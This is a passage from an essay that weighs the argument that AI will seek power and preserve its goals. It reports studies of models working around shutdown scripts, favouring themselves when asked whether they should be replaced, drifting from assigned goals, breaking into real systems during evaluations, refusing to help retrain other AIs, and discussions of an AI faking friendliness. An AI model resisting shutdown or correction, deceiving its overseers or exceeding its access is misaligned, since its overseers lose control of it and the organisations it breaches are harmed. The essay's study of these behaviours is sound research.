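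Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, seem to have found the opposite. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which they preferred from pairs of these, swapping the order to cancel out any bias towards the option listed first. Larger models had firmer preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, as in the tea, coffee and cocoa example. A utility function fitted to some of the choices predicted others well, and the researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense".

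Later work has confirmed the regularity but cast doubt on what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, but in behavioural experiments the preferences failed to become incentives. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models also made orderly economic choices, but economically irrelevant features still affected those choices.

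A model may not even have a single ranking. Suppose it picks A over B in 70 per cent of trials and B over C in 80 per cent. If it had one ranking plus random noise, it would pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, its preferences still don't run in a circle, so it passes Mazeika's check for cycles, but no single ranking plus noise can explain them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this kind in every model and dataset tested. The choices were better explained by several rankings, with different ones applying in different cases. A model like that is closer to Heylighen's crowd of values than to a paperclip maximiser.

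These results don't contradict those of Hägele and colleagues, who measured something else. Mazeika's models answered with a single letter, and a model can have consistent preferences over 500 outcomes yet lose track of its goal halfway through a long task. Behaviour over long tasks matters more for premise 3, and the evidence for consistency there is weaker. But an AI could be dangerous without being a perfect maximiser. It has to be consistent enough to carry out a harmful plan, and companies are working hard to make their agents carry out plans of every kind.

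### Why would most goals favour survival?

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an AI that pursues a goal consistently to protect itself and gather resources. Bostrom argues that these means would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and infers from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a simplified version. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and each state gives it a reward. A discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. The power that a state *s* confers is

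Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total discounted reward the agent can get from *s* onwards if it always acts optimally. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in *s*, because power should concern only what the agent can still affect. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, power is how well the agent could expect to do from *s* if it didn't yet know its goal.

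Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the state with more futures has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. By "most" they mean that if you shuffle the same rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour that state as favour the other. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, actions that keep more options open are more often the best. A machine that has shut down has only one future, in which it stays shut down, so shutdown is seldom the best choice.

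For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it pick any of nine others later. It cares only about which outcome it ends up with. If we assign the ten outcomes different values at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent will carry on nine times in ten, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. If carrying on kept 99 outcomes open, it would carry on 99 times in a hundred.

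The example also shows that the result depends heavily on how we count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 91 of these states and the world outside has nine outcomes, a random goal favours entering Dreamland 91% of the time. If we accept what the theorem implies about shutdown, it seems we should also accept that we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

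Defenders will say that this is a trick, because any sensible agent would see that counting one flock is much like counting another and would value them all about the same. Thorstad agrees, but he replies that this defense relies on an assumption about what the agent is likely to value, whereas the theorem was persuasive because it needed no such assumption.

### What about a goal that came from training?

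Belrose and Pope's reply to the counting argument applies here too. We can't infer the share of trained goals that favour survival from the share of random goals that do. Thorstad compares an agent that wants to be shut down with a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he gives to the two outcomes were swapped, he would rather rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to the list of things he could do to her, most of the possible swaps would favour a crime. But this doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out decent, because his upbringing did not shape his values at random.

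That is right, but it doesn't show which way training pushes. If engineers reward an agent for stopping when asked, shutdown could be its best outcome far more often than one time in ten. Companies do reward this, but they also reward agents for finishing tasks, which could make shutdown the best outcome less than one time in ten, because an agent can't finish a task after it has been shut down. We usually know something about a system's goals, whereas the theorem gives us a reason to expect trouble when we know nothing about them.

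Tarsney tries to preserve what is true in instrumental convergence without assuming that agents collect rewards state by state. In his model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in some outcome. A position gives the agent more power if it allows a wider range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes). He draws the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome.

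If one option allows every lottery that another allows and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the option that allows more. If the larger range of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger range, and would accept at least a small risk of something bad to get it. With a little idealisation, survival fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can always do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened if it had died. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it.

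Real choices, however, usually create some possibilities and remove others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *all* situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to one in four, leaving each of the others at one in twelve.

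An agent that finds every outcome perfect except one will rule out the bad one, which guarantees it a perfect outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome will prefer the boost, which gives it a one in four chance of getting that outcome, compared with one in nine if it rules out another. Which option gives an agent more power therefore depends on the kind of goal it has.

Tarsney finds an exception in absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An AI with nearly any goal would prefer this to nearly any alternative, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for an AI that has a good chance of controlling everything. It is much weaker for one with many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and may rule out other things the AI wants. This makes premise 4 dependent on premise 6, since an AI would be less tempted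 to seek power if capabilities rose slowly and many systems competed.

Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He also asks what follows if we assume almost nothing about an AI's desires. He finds some convergent aims, including a tendency to keep options open, but he doesn't find that they include power-seeking in any worrying sense. One of his reasons, as Thorstad reports it, is that disempowering humanity might itself close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to deal with. Gallow also objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then everyone has reason to want it, but only by definition, which is uninteresting. Tarsney quotes this objection and replies that his own results, though elementary, still show that an agent may run risks for the sake of power.

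### How much power is enough?

Thorstad's main objection is that people who use Bostrom's thesis conflate three claims: that power helps with most goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for extinction needs agents that care so little about such things that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

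Thorstad grants that some misalignment is very likely, but points out that an AI that thinks slightly too highly of green tea is misaligned too. To show how far such misalignment is from catastrophe, he asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research if curing cancer were its only aim. It refused, citing the need to save lives and avoid suffering.

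The bank example is persuasive, but the tumour test is not, because it shows only that the model can give the right answer. Given the work on stated preferences, we can't assume that a model will act on what it says. An agent's behaviour when it meets an obstacle to finishing a task is better evidence.

Shutdown is an obvious obstacle for an AI pursuing the wrong goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

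When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining *how* to comply. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system was going to replace them. A model strongly attached to its own survival should have resisted more in that case.

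Thorstad thinks most of this looks like confusion over conflicting orders, and he notes that nobody was at risk of harm in the test. A less comfortable reading is that the models worked around shutdown by default because it interfered with their task, which requires no survival instinct. This would be a small-scale version of Omohundro's chess robot, though clear instructions were enough to counteract the tendency.

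Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It shows that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses its off button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to, because being asked changes what it prefers. An AI could have preferences like the dog's, but somebody would have to succeed in training it to have them.

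### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested gained access to real systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

These incidents weaken some of the more reassuring arguments. Heylighen expects a model to avoid harmful steps because they are implausible continuations of what people write, but these agents took them anyway. A break-in is also hard to describe as random errors, since it usually takes several steps that build on one another.

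These incidents give some support to premise 4, but less than the headlines suggest. The agents did enter systems without permission, and access, like information, is useful for a wide range of goals. But the evaluations were about hacking, so the agents didn't have to come up with the idea of attacking, only to attack the wrong target. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, it may not have been clear to the models which systems were off limits. A break-in also doesn't show how far an agent's aims extend, since an agent whose only goal is to pass its test may have a use for one company's servers but not for the rest of the world.

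There is now direct evidence that AI agents sometimes overstep their permissions during a task, but none yet that they seek power on the scale that the argument for extinction requires. We shouldn't infer much from that absence, because on Tarsney's account the incentive to seek power is strongest for an agent with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, and no agent in 2026 had such a chance.

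## Would an AI keep its goal as it improves?

An AI that sought power to pursue a bad goal would be less frightening if it were likely to outgrow that goal, as people often do. Premise 5 implies that a superintelligence would keep its goal because of goal preservation, its tendency to block changes to that goal.

The usual illustration is about Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. In the version given by *preference stability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he thinks that would be bad. He might be happy with the murders afterward, but he decides whether to take the pill based on the values he has before taking it.

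In the story, Gandhi's refusal depends on his knowing what the pill does and judging the result by his current values. If he thought the pill was a vitamin, he might well take it.

Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than survival for a machine. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy still has the same goal. But he also lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might serve its goal best by changing it, and Omohundro claims only that "almost all" systems will protect their utility functions.

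An agent may sometimes have reason to change its own goals. If part of a goal takes a lot of memory or computation and will almost certainly never matter, the agent may delete that part. It may also have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become someone motivated by compassion. And if other people care what the agent's goals are, that can give it a reason to change them to please or annoy those people. Häggström's story of the captured paperclip-maker is an extreme case of this last reason.

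Bostrom's remaining exception is that an agent whose goals are visible to others may change them to influence how others treat it. Nobody will make a deal with an agent that looks ready to cheat, so the agent may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let its partners check that it has. Similarly, a paperclip-maker that expected blackmail might rewrite itself to hate giving in to blackmail above everything else. Blackmailers who could verify the change would leave it alone. The change would last even after the blackmailers were gone, because the agent would no longer want to change back.

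This exception could make an AI friendly only if people can reliably read its goals, which engineers can't yet do. If people refused to run any AI with hostile goals, an AI built to make paperclips might do best to adopt friendly ones. But if it could deceive people, it would make more paperclips by keeping its original goal and pretending to be friendly.

### Three agents and a chess game

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed the argument for goal preservation mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They found that it holds for one kind of agent and fails for two others, though all three maximise something.

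In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it picks the utility function it will have from the next step on. If it picks the one it already has, nothing changes. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by the discount rate γ. Standing at step t, the three agents give the future these values, where the sums run over every step k from t onwards:

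Hedonistic agent: E[ Σ γ^(k−t) · uₖ₊₁ ]

Ignorant agent: E[ Σ γ^(k−t) · uₜ ]

Realistic agent: E′[ Σ γ^(k−t) · uₜ ]

Here uₜ is the agent's current utility function, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have just after step k. E is the total the agent expects if it assumes that it will keep choosing actions the way it does now, however it modifies itself. E′ is the total it expects if it realises that a rewritten agent will act differently.

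Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and playing chess without the command would earn an average of 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 5.

The hedonistic agent scores the future by the goals it will have then. After the command, every step is worth 1, which adds up to 10, the highest total possible, so the agent types the command and has no further reason to think about chess. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and would be hard to stop. In milder cases it wouldn't mind being switched off.

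The ignorant agent scores the future by its current goal, but it expects to keep playing chess as before, whatever it types. It expects a total of 5 whether or not it enters the command, so it may enter the command by accident. It is like a Gandhi who doesn't know that pills affect people. Everitt and colleagues think designers will typically build an agent like this if they treat it as separate from the world and unaffected by its own actions.

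Only the realistic agent behaves like Gandhi in the story. It predicts that its rewritten self would have no reason to play well. If careless play earned 0.1 a step, using the command would be worth about 1 by the agent's current goal, while carrying on would be worth 5, so it leaves the command alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every later version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original goal, in the events that actually occur. It can still rewrite its own code, for example to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues showed that this condition isn't necessary.

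Everitt and colleagues concede that their result for the realistic agent, that it performs well by the standard of its original goal, is nearly a tautology. The contrast with the other two agents is more informative, because it shows that a maximising agent will not necessarily preserve its goal. Whether it does depends on how it evaluates its own future, and they worry that ordinary reinforcement learning pushes towards the hedonistic design.

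The realistic agent's changes are also safe only as judged by its original goal. If its designers made a mistake in that goal and want to correct it, the agent will resist them. If they built it to learn gradually what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning, because learning would change its goal. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports wins.

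The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. Everitt and colleagues say that future work should relax this assumption, which is a big one to make about a neural network. Nobody, including the network itself, can yet tell from its billions of numbers what it will pursue after some of them change. A system that can't tell which changes would alter its goal could refuse them all, but then it wouldn't improve. At present the system doesn't have that choice, because its makers decide when to retrain it.

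### Could it have good reasons to change?

Some philosophers question the idea that an agent has a final goal it can only serve. Totschnig (2020) notes in *Fully Autonomous AI* that engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, and they take for granted that its goal is fixed. Philosophers usually mean something more demanding, the capacity to decide for oneself what one's goal will be. The argument for goal preservation implies that no rational machine could have this capacity, but Totschnig thinks the argument depends on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He thinks a general AI "may very well" change its final goal as it develops its understanding of the world.

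An AI's goal could become unclear as it learns more, because any goal has to be stated in terms of some picture of the world. Suppose engineers tell an AI to keep as many species as possible alive in a lake. It then learns that biologists define "species" in several ways, which give different counts for the same lake. Its instructions don't specify which definition to use, so it has to work out what the goal was. The argument for goal preservation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent already knows what its goal is.

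Defenders reply that the AI must decide on some basis, and that this basis was already among its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make this reply in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on their book's website, where they argue that an AI will fix its flaws according to its own current idea of a flaw. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder, and is likely to become more dangerous. They add that an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably has no wish to start caring about it.

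They are right that revision has to start from something. But if everything that could lead an agent to revise its goals counts as one of its goals, then it is true by definition that agents revise their goals only in light of their goals. It doesn't follow from this that the paperclip-maker will keep its goal of making paperclips. Häggström conceded a similar circularity in his own account.

Whether an AI keeps its goal may depend on what else it values. An agent with a jumble of values can use some of them to revise others, and may end up with very different values, while an agent with one precisely stated goal has nothing to weigh that goal against. Language models seem closer to the first kind because they have several rankings of outcomes.

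Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could have conflicting drives, but they think this makes things worse, because even if engineers gave it a few humane goals, the AI could undo that progress "in an afternoon" once it began to reflect. For example, an AI that started with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

So in their view, bad goals tend to survive reflection and good ones tend not to. These claims seem inconsistent, but both can be true if humane goals are a tiny fraction of possible goals and reflection doesn't tend to lead to them. This is the counting argument from premise 2 again, and it needs a reason to think that reflection doesn't favor humane goals. Their reason is that AIs lack the human motivational system, in which kinder impulses compete with spiteful ones. That may be true, but if Heylighen is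 right, language models pick up something similar from human writing.

If an AI doesn't preserve its goals as it improves, quite a lot of the fear still applies. An AI can do great damage while its goals are changing, and one that began with good goals might lose them. But we could no longer assume that a mistake would be permanent, and we would have one less reason to expect an AI to fight anyone who tried to correct it.

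### What do models say about changing?

Nobody can yet test the kind of goal preservation the argument depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that today's AIs cannot remake themselves at will, any more than people can. Researchers have instead had to study things that are easier to observe, starting with what models say.

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, a LessWrong essay, reports which changes to themselves 22 models from five companies said they would want. All the models rejected clearly harmful changes, such as becoming deceptive or hostile, but their other preferences differed by company. The essay summarises each model's preference for well-aligned changes as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Anthropic's models scored between 0.62 and 0.72, while xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 0.037, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

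The essay concludes that companies have to aim for alignment in training, and that models would not become aligned by themselves. If every sufficiently capable model were moving towards the same good values, we would expect different companies' models to differ less.

But these are only self-reports, and If Anyone Builds It gives a good reason to discount them. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. Its answer was a deeper understanding of context over time, including memories of earlier conversations. They don't think we can learn anything from this answer, because language models also generate claims that they are hungry, or that they met someone while on vacation with their ex-wife.

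The AI researcher Fabien Roger spent a day testing whether models would help give an AI very different values, for example by writing a program to produce training data for it. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 usually refused when the new values sounded harmful, but models from other companies usually did not.

Roger attaches large caveats to these results. Each figure comes from only three requests. The Claude models also refused some harmless changes, so odd wording accounts for part of the effect. Their refusals were inconsistent, too. They did not refuse a request for training data in which an AI expresses no concern about being modified or shut down and actively helps, as long as it still refuses to help with weapons of mass destruction. The models from other companies did not always comply fully either. When Roger asked for help with an AI that would never refuse anything,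 they often supplied placeholders instead of examples of harmful behaviour, which would probably have spoiled the training.

These refusals don't look much like an agent guarding its own goal, because the change was to another AI, and Roger thinks the values Claude models object to include a very strong drive for self-preservation. He is more concerned that if AIs later do most of the work of AI research and their makers find a flaw in their values, refusals could hinder fixing it. He considers this one of the easier alignment problems, since a refusal is visible and a company could keep a separate AI for the job.

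### Would a model vote for its own replacement?

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid asking models about their motives. They wrote a program that generated 1,000 cases in which a company has one AI system in use and another that could replace it. The candidate's average score on a few standard tests is always higher, typically by about 2 percentage points and never by more than 5. They then gave each case to 23 models twice, telling each model once that it was the system in use and once that it was the candidate.

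The *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, but installing the new one when it plays the new one. A model whose recommendations didn't depend on its role would score zero.

Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. A version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering had the highest rate, at 77.7 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5 per cent. General ability did not predict the rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 per cent and its successor GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent. When models played the old system, they invented drawbacks to switching, then dismissed the same drawbacks when they played the candidate.

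A high score would be alarming if it showed a wish to survive, but a model that argued for whichever side it was given would get one too. Migliarini and colleagues tested this by having models judge the cases as outsiders. The outsiders' verdicts were closer to the candidate's than to the old system's, and the researchers conclude that resistance to replacement mainly causes the effect. Their test doesn't settle the question, because the candidate is the better system in every case. An impartial judge will tend to side with it, so a model speaking for the old system will look biased even if models in both roles are only arguing their assigned side.

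Reasoning lowered the rate, for example from 85.6 to 41.6 per cent in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. But some of this improvement may come from models recognising a test, because the rate for a larger Qwen model that reasons fell from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent when the researchers told it that the exercise was an evaluation. When they told the same model to accept replacement, its rate fell to 3.2 per cent.

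The rate also fell, to 16.7 per cent, when the researchers described the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the old system, meaning the same model with some extra training. It rose slightly when they called the candidate a competitor. The fall is the most interesting result for premise 5, because an agent that cared about its goal might respond this way if it expected a fine-tuned version of itself to share that goal. However, the cases never mention the candidate's goal. And if a model's own goal is to serve the company, as intended, goal preservation gives it no reason to keep its job. It would vote to be replaced, because the better system would serve the company better.

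Even a very low rate needs careful interpretation. In another test, with real products and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement in 51 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the challenger, and some challengers had worse scores than it did. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that the model was too deferential to weigh the evidence.

### Do agents stay on task?

The remaining experiments test directly whether an agent keeps a stable goal, by giving it an objective and watching what it does over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agent then received emails from stakeholders and news about successful rivals that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but it was never told to switch.

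*Goal drift* is the difference between how the agent invests under this pressure and how it invests without it. An agent that normally puts 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that fit its goal, but only 60 per cent under pressure, has a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions merely stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models drifted most. Drift fell sharply when the instructions called profit the agent's "one and only goal".

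A harder version tested for what Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call *intrinsification*, in which a system starts to treat a means as an end. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 rounds, with a history of more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In 240 runs, it never made a new investment that strayed from the goal, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell its old ones.

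Arike and colleagues then tested what causes drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking rounds with filler of the same length, most of the drift went away, so the length of the record was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased with the amount of gibberish. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents drift because they copy the pattern of behaviour in their own records. On this account, the agent drifts without reconsidering its goal.

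Newer models resist the pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the newer models showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 rounds. The researchers then had the newer models continue from a record of GPT-4o mini drifting. Several began to drift too, and others identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably in every version of the test.

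Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the models' original instructions to say that the goal was cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The researchers can't say whether those two models had noticed the new instructions, so their persistence may not be goal preservation. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched, which would be odd if the model were attached to profit.

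AI agents fail in stranger ways on longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs with a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly linked to the model's working memory filling up. Drift is still a problem in late 2026, and to correct it, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training a separate AI to watch an agent and nudge it back to its task.

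All these goals came from written instructions, which a developer can quickly replace. A goal instilled by training could be much harder to change, and some models have acted to protect their existing values during training without anyone telling them to. This behavior is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom meant than anything in the trading simulations.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that behaviour in one kind of test is a poor guide to behaviour in another. The model usually refused to help give another AI harmful values, but it let almost any rival replace it. Its standard version kept maximising profit after the researchers had changed its orders. Taken separately, these results suggest that it protects its values, doesn't mind disappearing, or is slow to take in new instructions. None of them shows what the model would do if it could edit itself.

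The claim that an AI would keep its goal as it improves is still supported only by argument. That argument is nearly conclusive for an agent that knows what a change would do to it and judges the change by its present goal. But nobody has shown that training produces such agents, and a system that could improve itself before it understood itself would have to guess which changes would preserve its goal.

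## Would an AI build a successor with a different goal?

An AI that had to guess which changes would preserve its goal would face much the same problem as the people who built it. Defenders of the argument say that engineers cannot reliably choose what a system more capable than themselves will pursue. If that is because the problem is hard, and not because engineers are careless, then an AI that builds something more capable than itself faces it too. The AI also has a lot to lose, since a paperclip-maker whose more capable successor has a different goal can expect the successor to use its paperclips as raw material.

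The harder alignment is, the more likely an AI's successor is to have a different goal, so an AI with any foresight has less reason to build one. An economist and a legal scholar have each argued that such an AI would usually choose not to build a successor.

### A paperclip AI in the jungle

The economist Joshua Gans (2018) starts *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* from a "jungle economy", in which agents take things from each other instead of trading. Each agent can seize everything owned by anyone weaker, without losing anything in the process. People's strengths run from 0 to 1. The economy also has one AI, which owns nothing at first and wants to make paperclips.

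According to Gans's Proposition 1, the AI ends up with everything if it is stronger than the strongest person and still has a use for one more unit of resources when it already has all the others. A machine that can make paperclips only from metal doesn't meet the second condition, because it has no use for forests until it finds a way to make paperclips from other materials.

Proposition 2 drops the assumption that the AI is strong to begin with. It now starts at strength 0 and has to pay for more. If f(s) is what the person at strength *s* owns, and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength *y*, the AI picks the *y* that leaves it with the most:

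∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI keeps overtaking people as long as the next person owns more than it costs to overtake them. If that is true of every person, it overtakes everyone. Suppose people own equal amounts that add up to 1. If c(y) is y²/4, the AI overtakes everyone, having spent a quarter of the world's resources to get the rest. If c(y) is y², it stops halfway, because overtaking anyone above that point would cost more than that person owns. The AI also has to pay for each step out of what it has already taken, so the first step must cost almost nothing.

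So far, Gans has stated the usual fear in economic notation. He then adds two assumptions about how an AI gets stronger. A1 is that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, since specialists learn faster than generalists. A2 is that gaining power requires distinct abilities. Together they imply that an AI seeking power as fast as possible has to switch on another AI that specialises in gaining it.

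Anyone who switches on an AI, whether a person or a machine, has what Gans calls a control problem if the new AI has different interests from its maker, wants more than its maker and everyone weaker own between them, and ends up stronger than its maker. A paperclip AI that switched on a power-seeking specialist would have this problem. The specialist would use whatever it could get to gain more power, including the paperclip AI's resources, leaving none of them for paperclips. The paperclip AI can make at least some paperclips if it leaves the specialist off, so it won't switch it on. This is Proposition 3, which holds that under A1 and A2, no AI that isn't itself a power-seeker will switch one on.

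A power-seeking AI will still switch on research specialists, because they gain no power and it can cut off their resources. By the same reasoning, a research specialist won't switch on a power-seeker either. The AIs stay weak and have to trade for what they need, which leaves people no worse off.

The paperclip AI could order the specialist to hand over what it seizes, but Gans thinks this would fail. Bostrom's agent never stops counting its 32 paperclips because it can never be certain of the total. Similarly, the specialist could never be certain that it had gathered enough power or that nobody would need it again. Since switching itself off would be irreversible, it would go on accumulating power with resources that its maker wanted for paperclips.

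Gans acknowledges that his result depends on self-improvement producing a separate agent. If a single AI can grow more powerful while committing its later self to its original goal, it has no control problem, and Proposition 2 applies again. Gans says his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this, and he suggests that researchers focus on the question.

A1 also looks doubtful as a description of how AI improves. Companies mostly get better systems by training general models, and a model that is good at writing software has many of the skills it needs to break into other people's software. So it might be hard to build an AI that specializes in research but has no capacity to gain power.

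### Bending and casting

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without A1. He takes the standard argument for granted, including orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and applies it to an AI that is thinking of building a better one. (He says that words like "want" and "fear" can be metaphors here. He needs only that a capable AI acts as if it had such states.)

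An existing AI (AI1) that builds a successor (AI2) seems to have an advantage over people, who can't write down everything they care about. AI1's makers trained it with an explicit reward rule, and AI1 could train AI2 with a copy of that rule. But if the rule rewards each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, AI1 will have built a more capable competitor. AI1 could avoid this by using a single shared rule, rather than separate copies, to reward both systems, or by retraining itself to become AI2.

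Salib thinks these methods fail too, because of goal misgeneralisation. Although the rule rewarded AI1 for making paperclips, AI1 may have come to value something that went along with reward in training, such as bending metal into the right shape. The more capable AI2 might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient, and come to value casting instead. AI2 would then be an improvement under the rule, but it would also be a powerful system using up metal that AI1 wants to bend. AI1 can't simply copy its own goal into AI2 either, because it would have to find that goal among billions of numbers that no one, including AI1, can interpret.

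He gives three reasons to expect this by default. First, many goals correlate with the intended one during training, and training reinforces whichever the system happens to find first. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan with. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast. Third, developers discard AIs that visibly pursue the reward itself.

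These are good reasons to expect AI2's goal to differ from the rule, but weaker reasons to expect it to differ from AI1's goal, since the two systems could misunderstand the same rule in the same way. If AI2 starts out as a copy of AI1, it starts with the goal of bending, and the extra training would have to replace that goal with casting.

AI1 might also grow without new training, by making a million copies of itself or running on faster chips. Salib replies that an AI rewarded for its own work will probably learn a goal that refers to itself. If AI1's goal is to maximise the metal that *AI1* bends, each copy will aim to maximise the metal it bends itself, so the copies will be rivals. Large groups, such as companies and governments, also do things that none of their members intended. Salib considers better hardware less risky, but points out that AI1 might have to build a chip factory,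 which people could notice, and that its priorities might change if it ran much faster.

These worries seem manageable. AI1 could give each copy one short task, forbid it to copy itself, and delete the copy afterwards. It could rent chips. It could also add a search engine or a calculator without changing the network that contains its goal, then use these added abilities to check the next change more carefully. Salib could fairly reply that cautious steps bring smaller gains, but an AI that refused to train a successor might still become very powerful this way. He mentions in a footnote that millions of human-level AIs, left free to coordinate, could together amount to a superintelligence.

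### Which ability comes first?

Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself also depends on its abilities. Salib considers three: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its own goals. These could appear in six different orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
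| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Holds back from the start | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Holds back from the start | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

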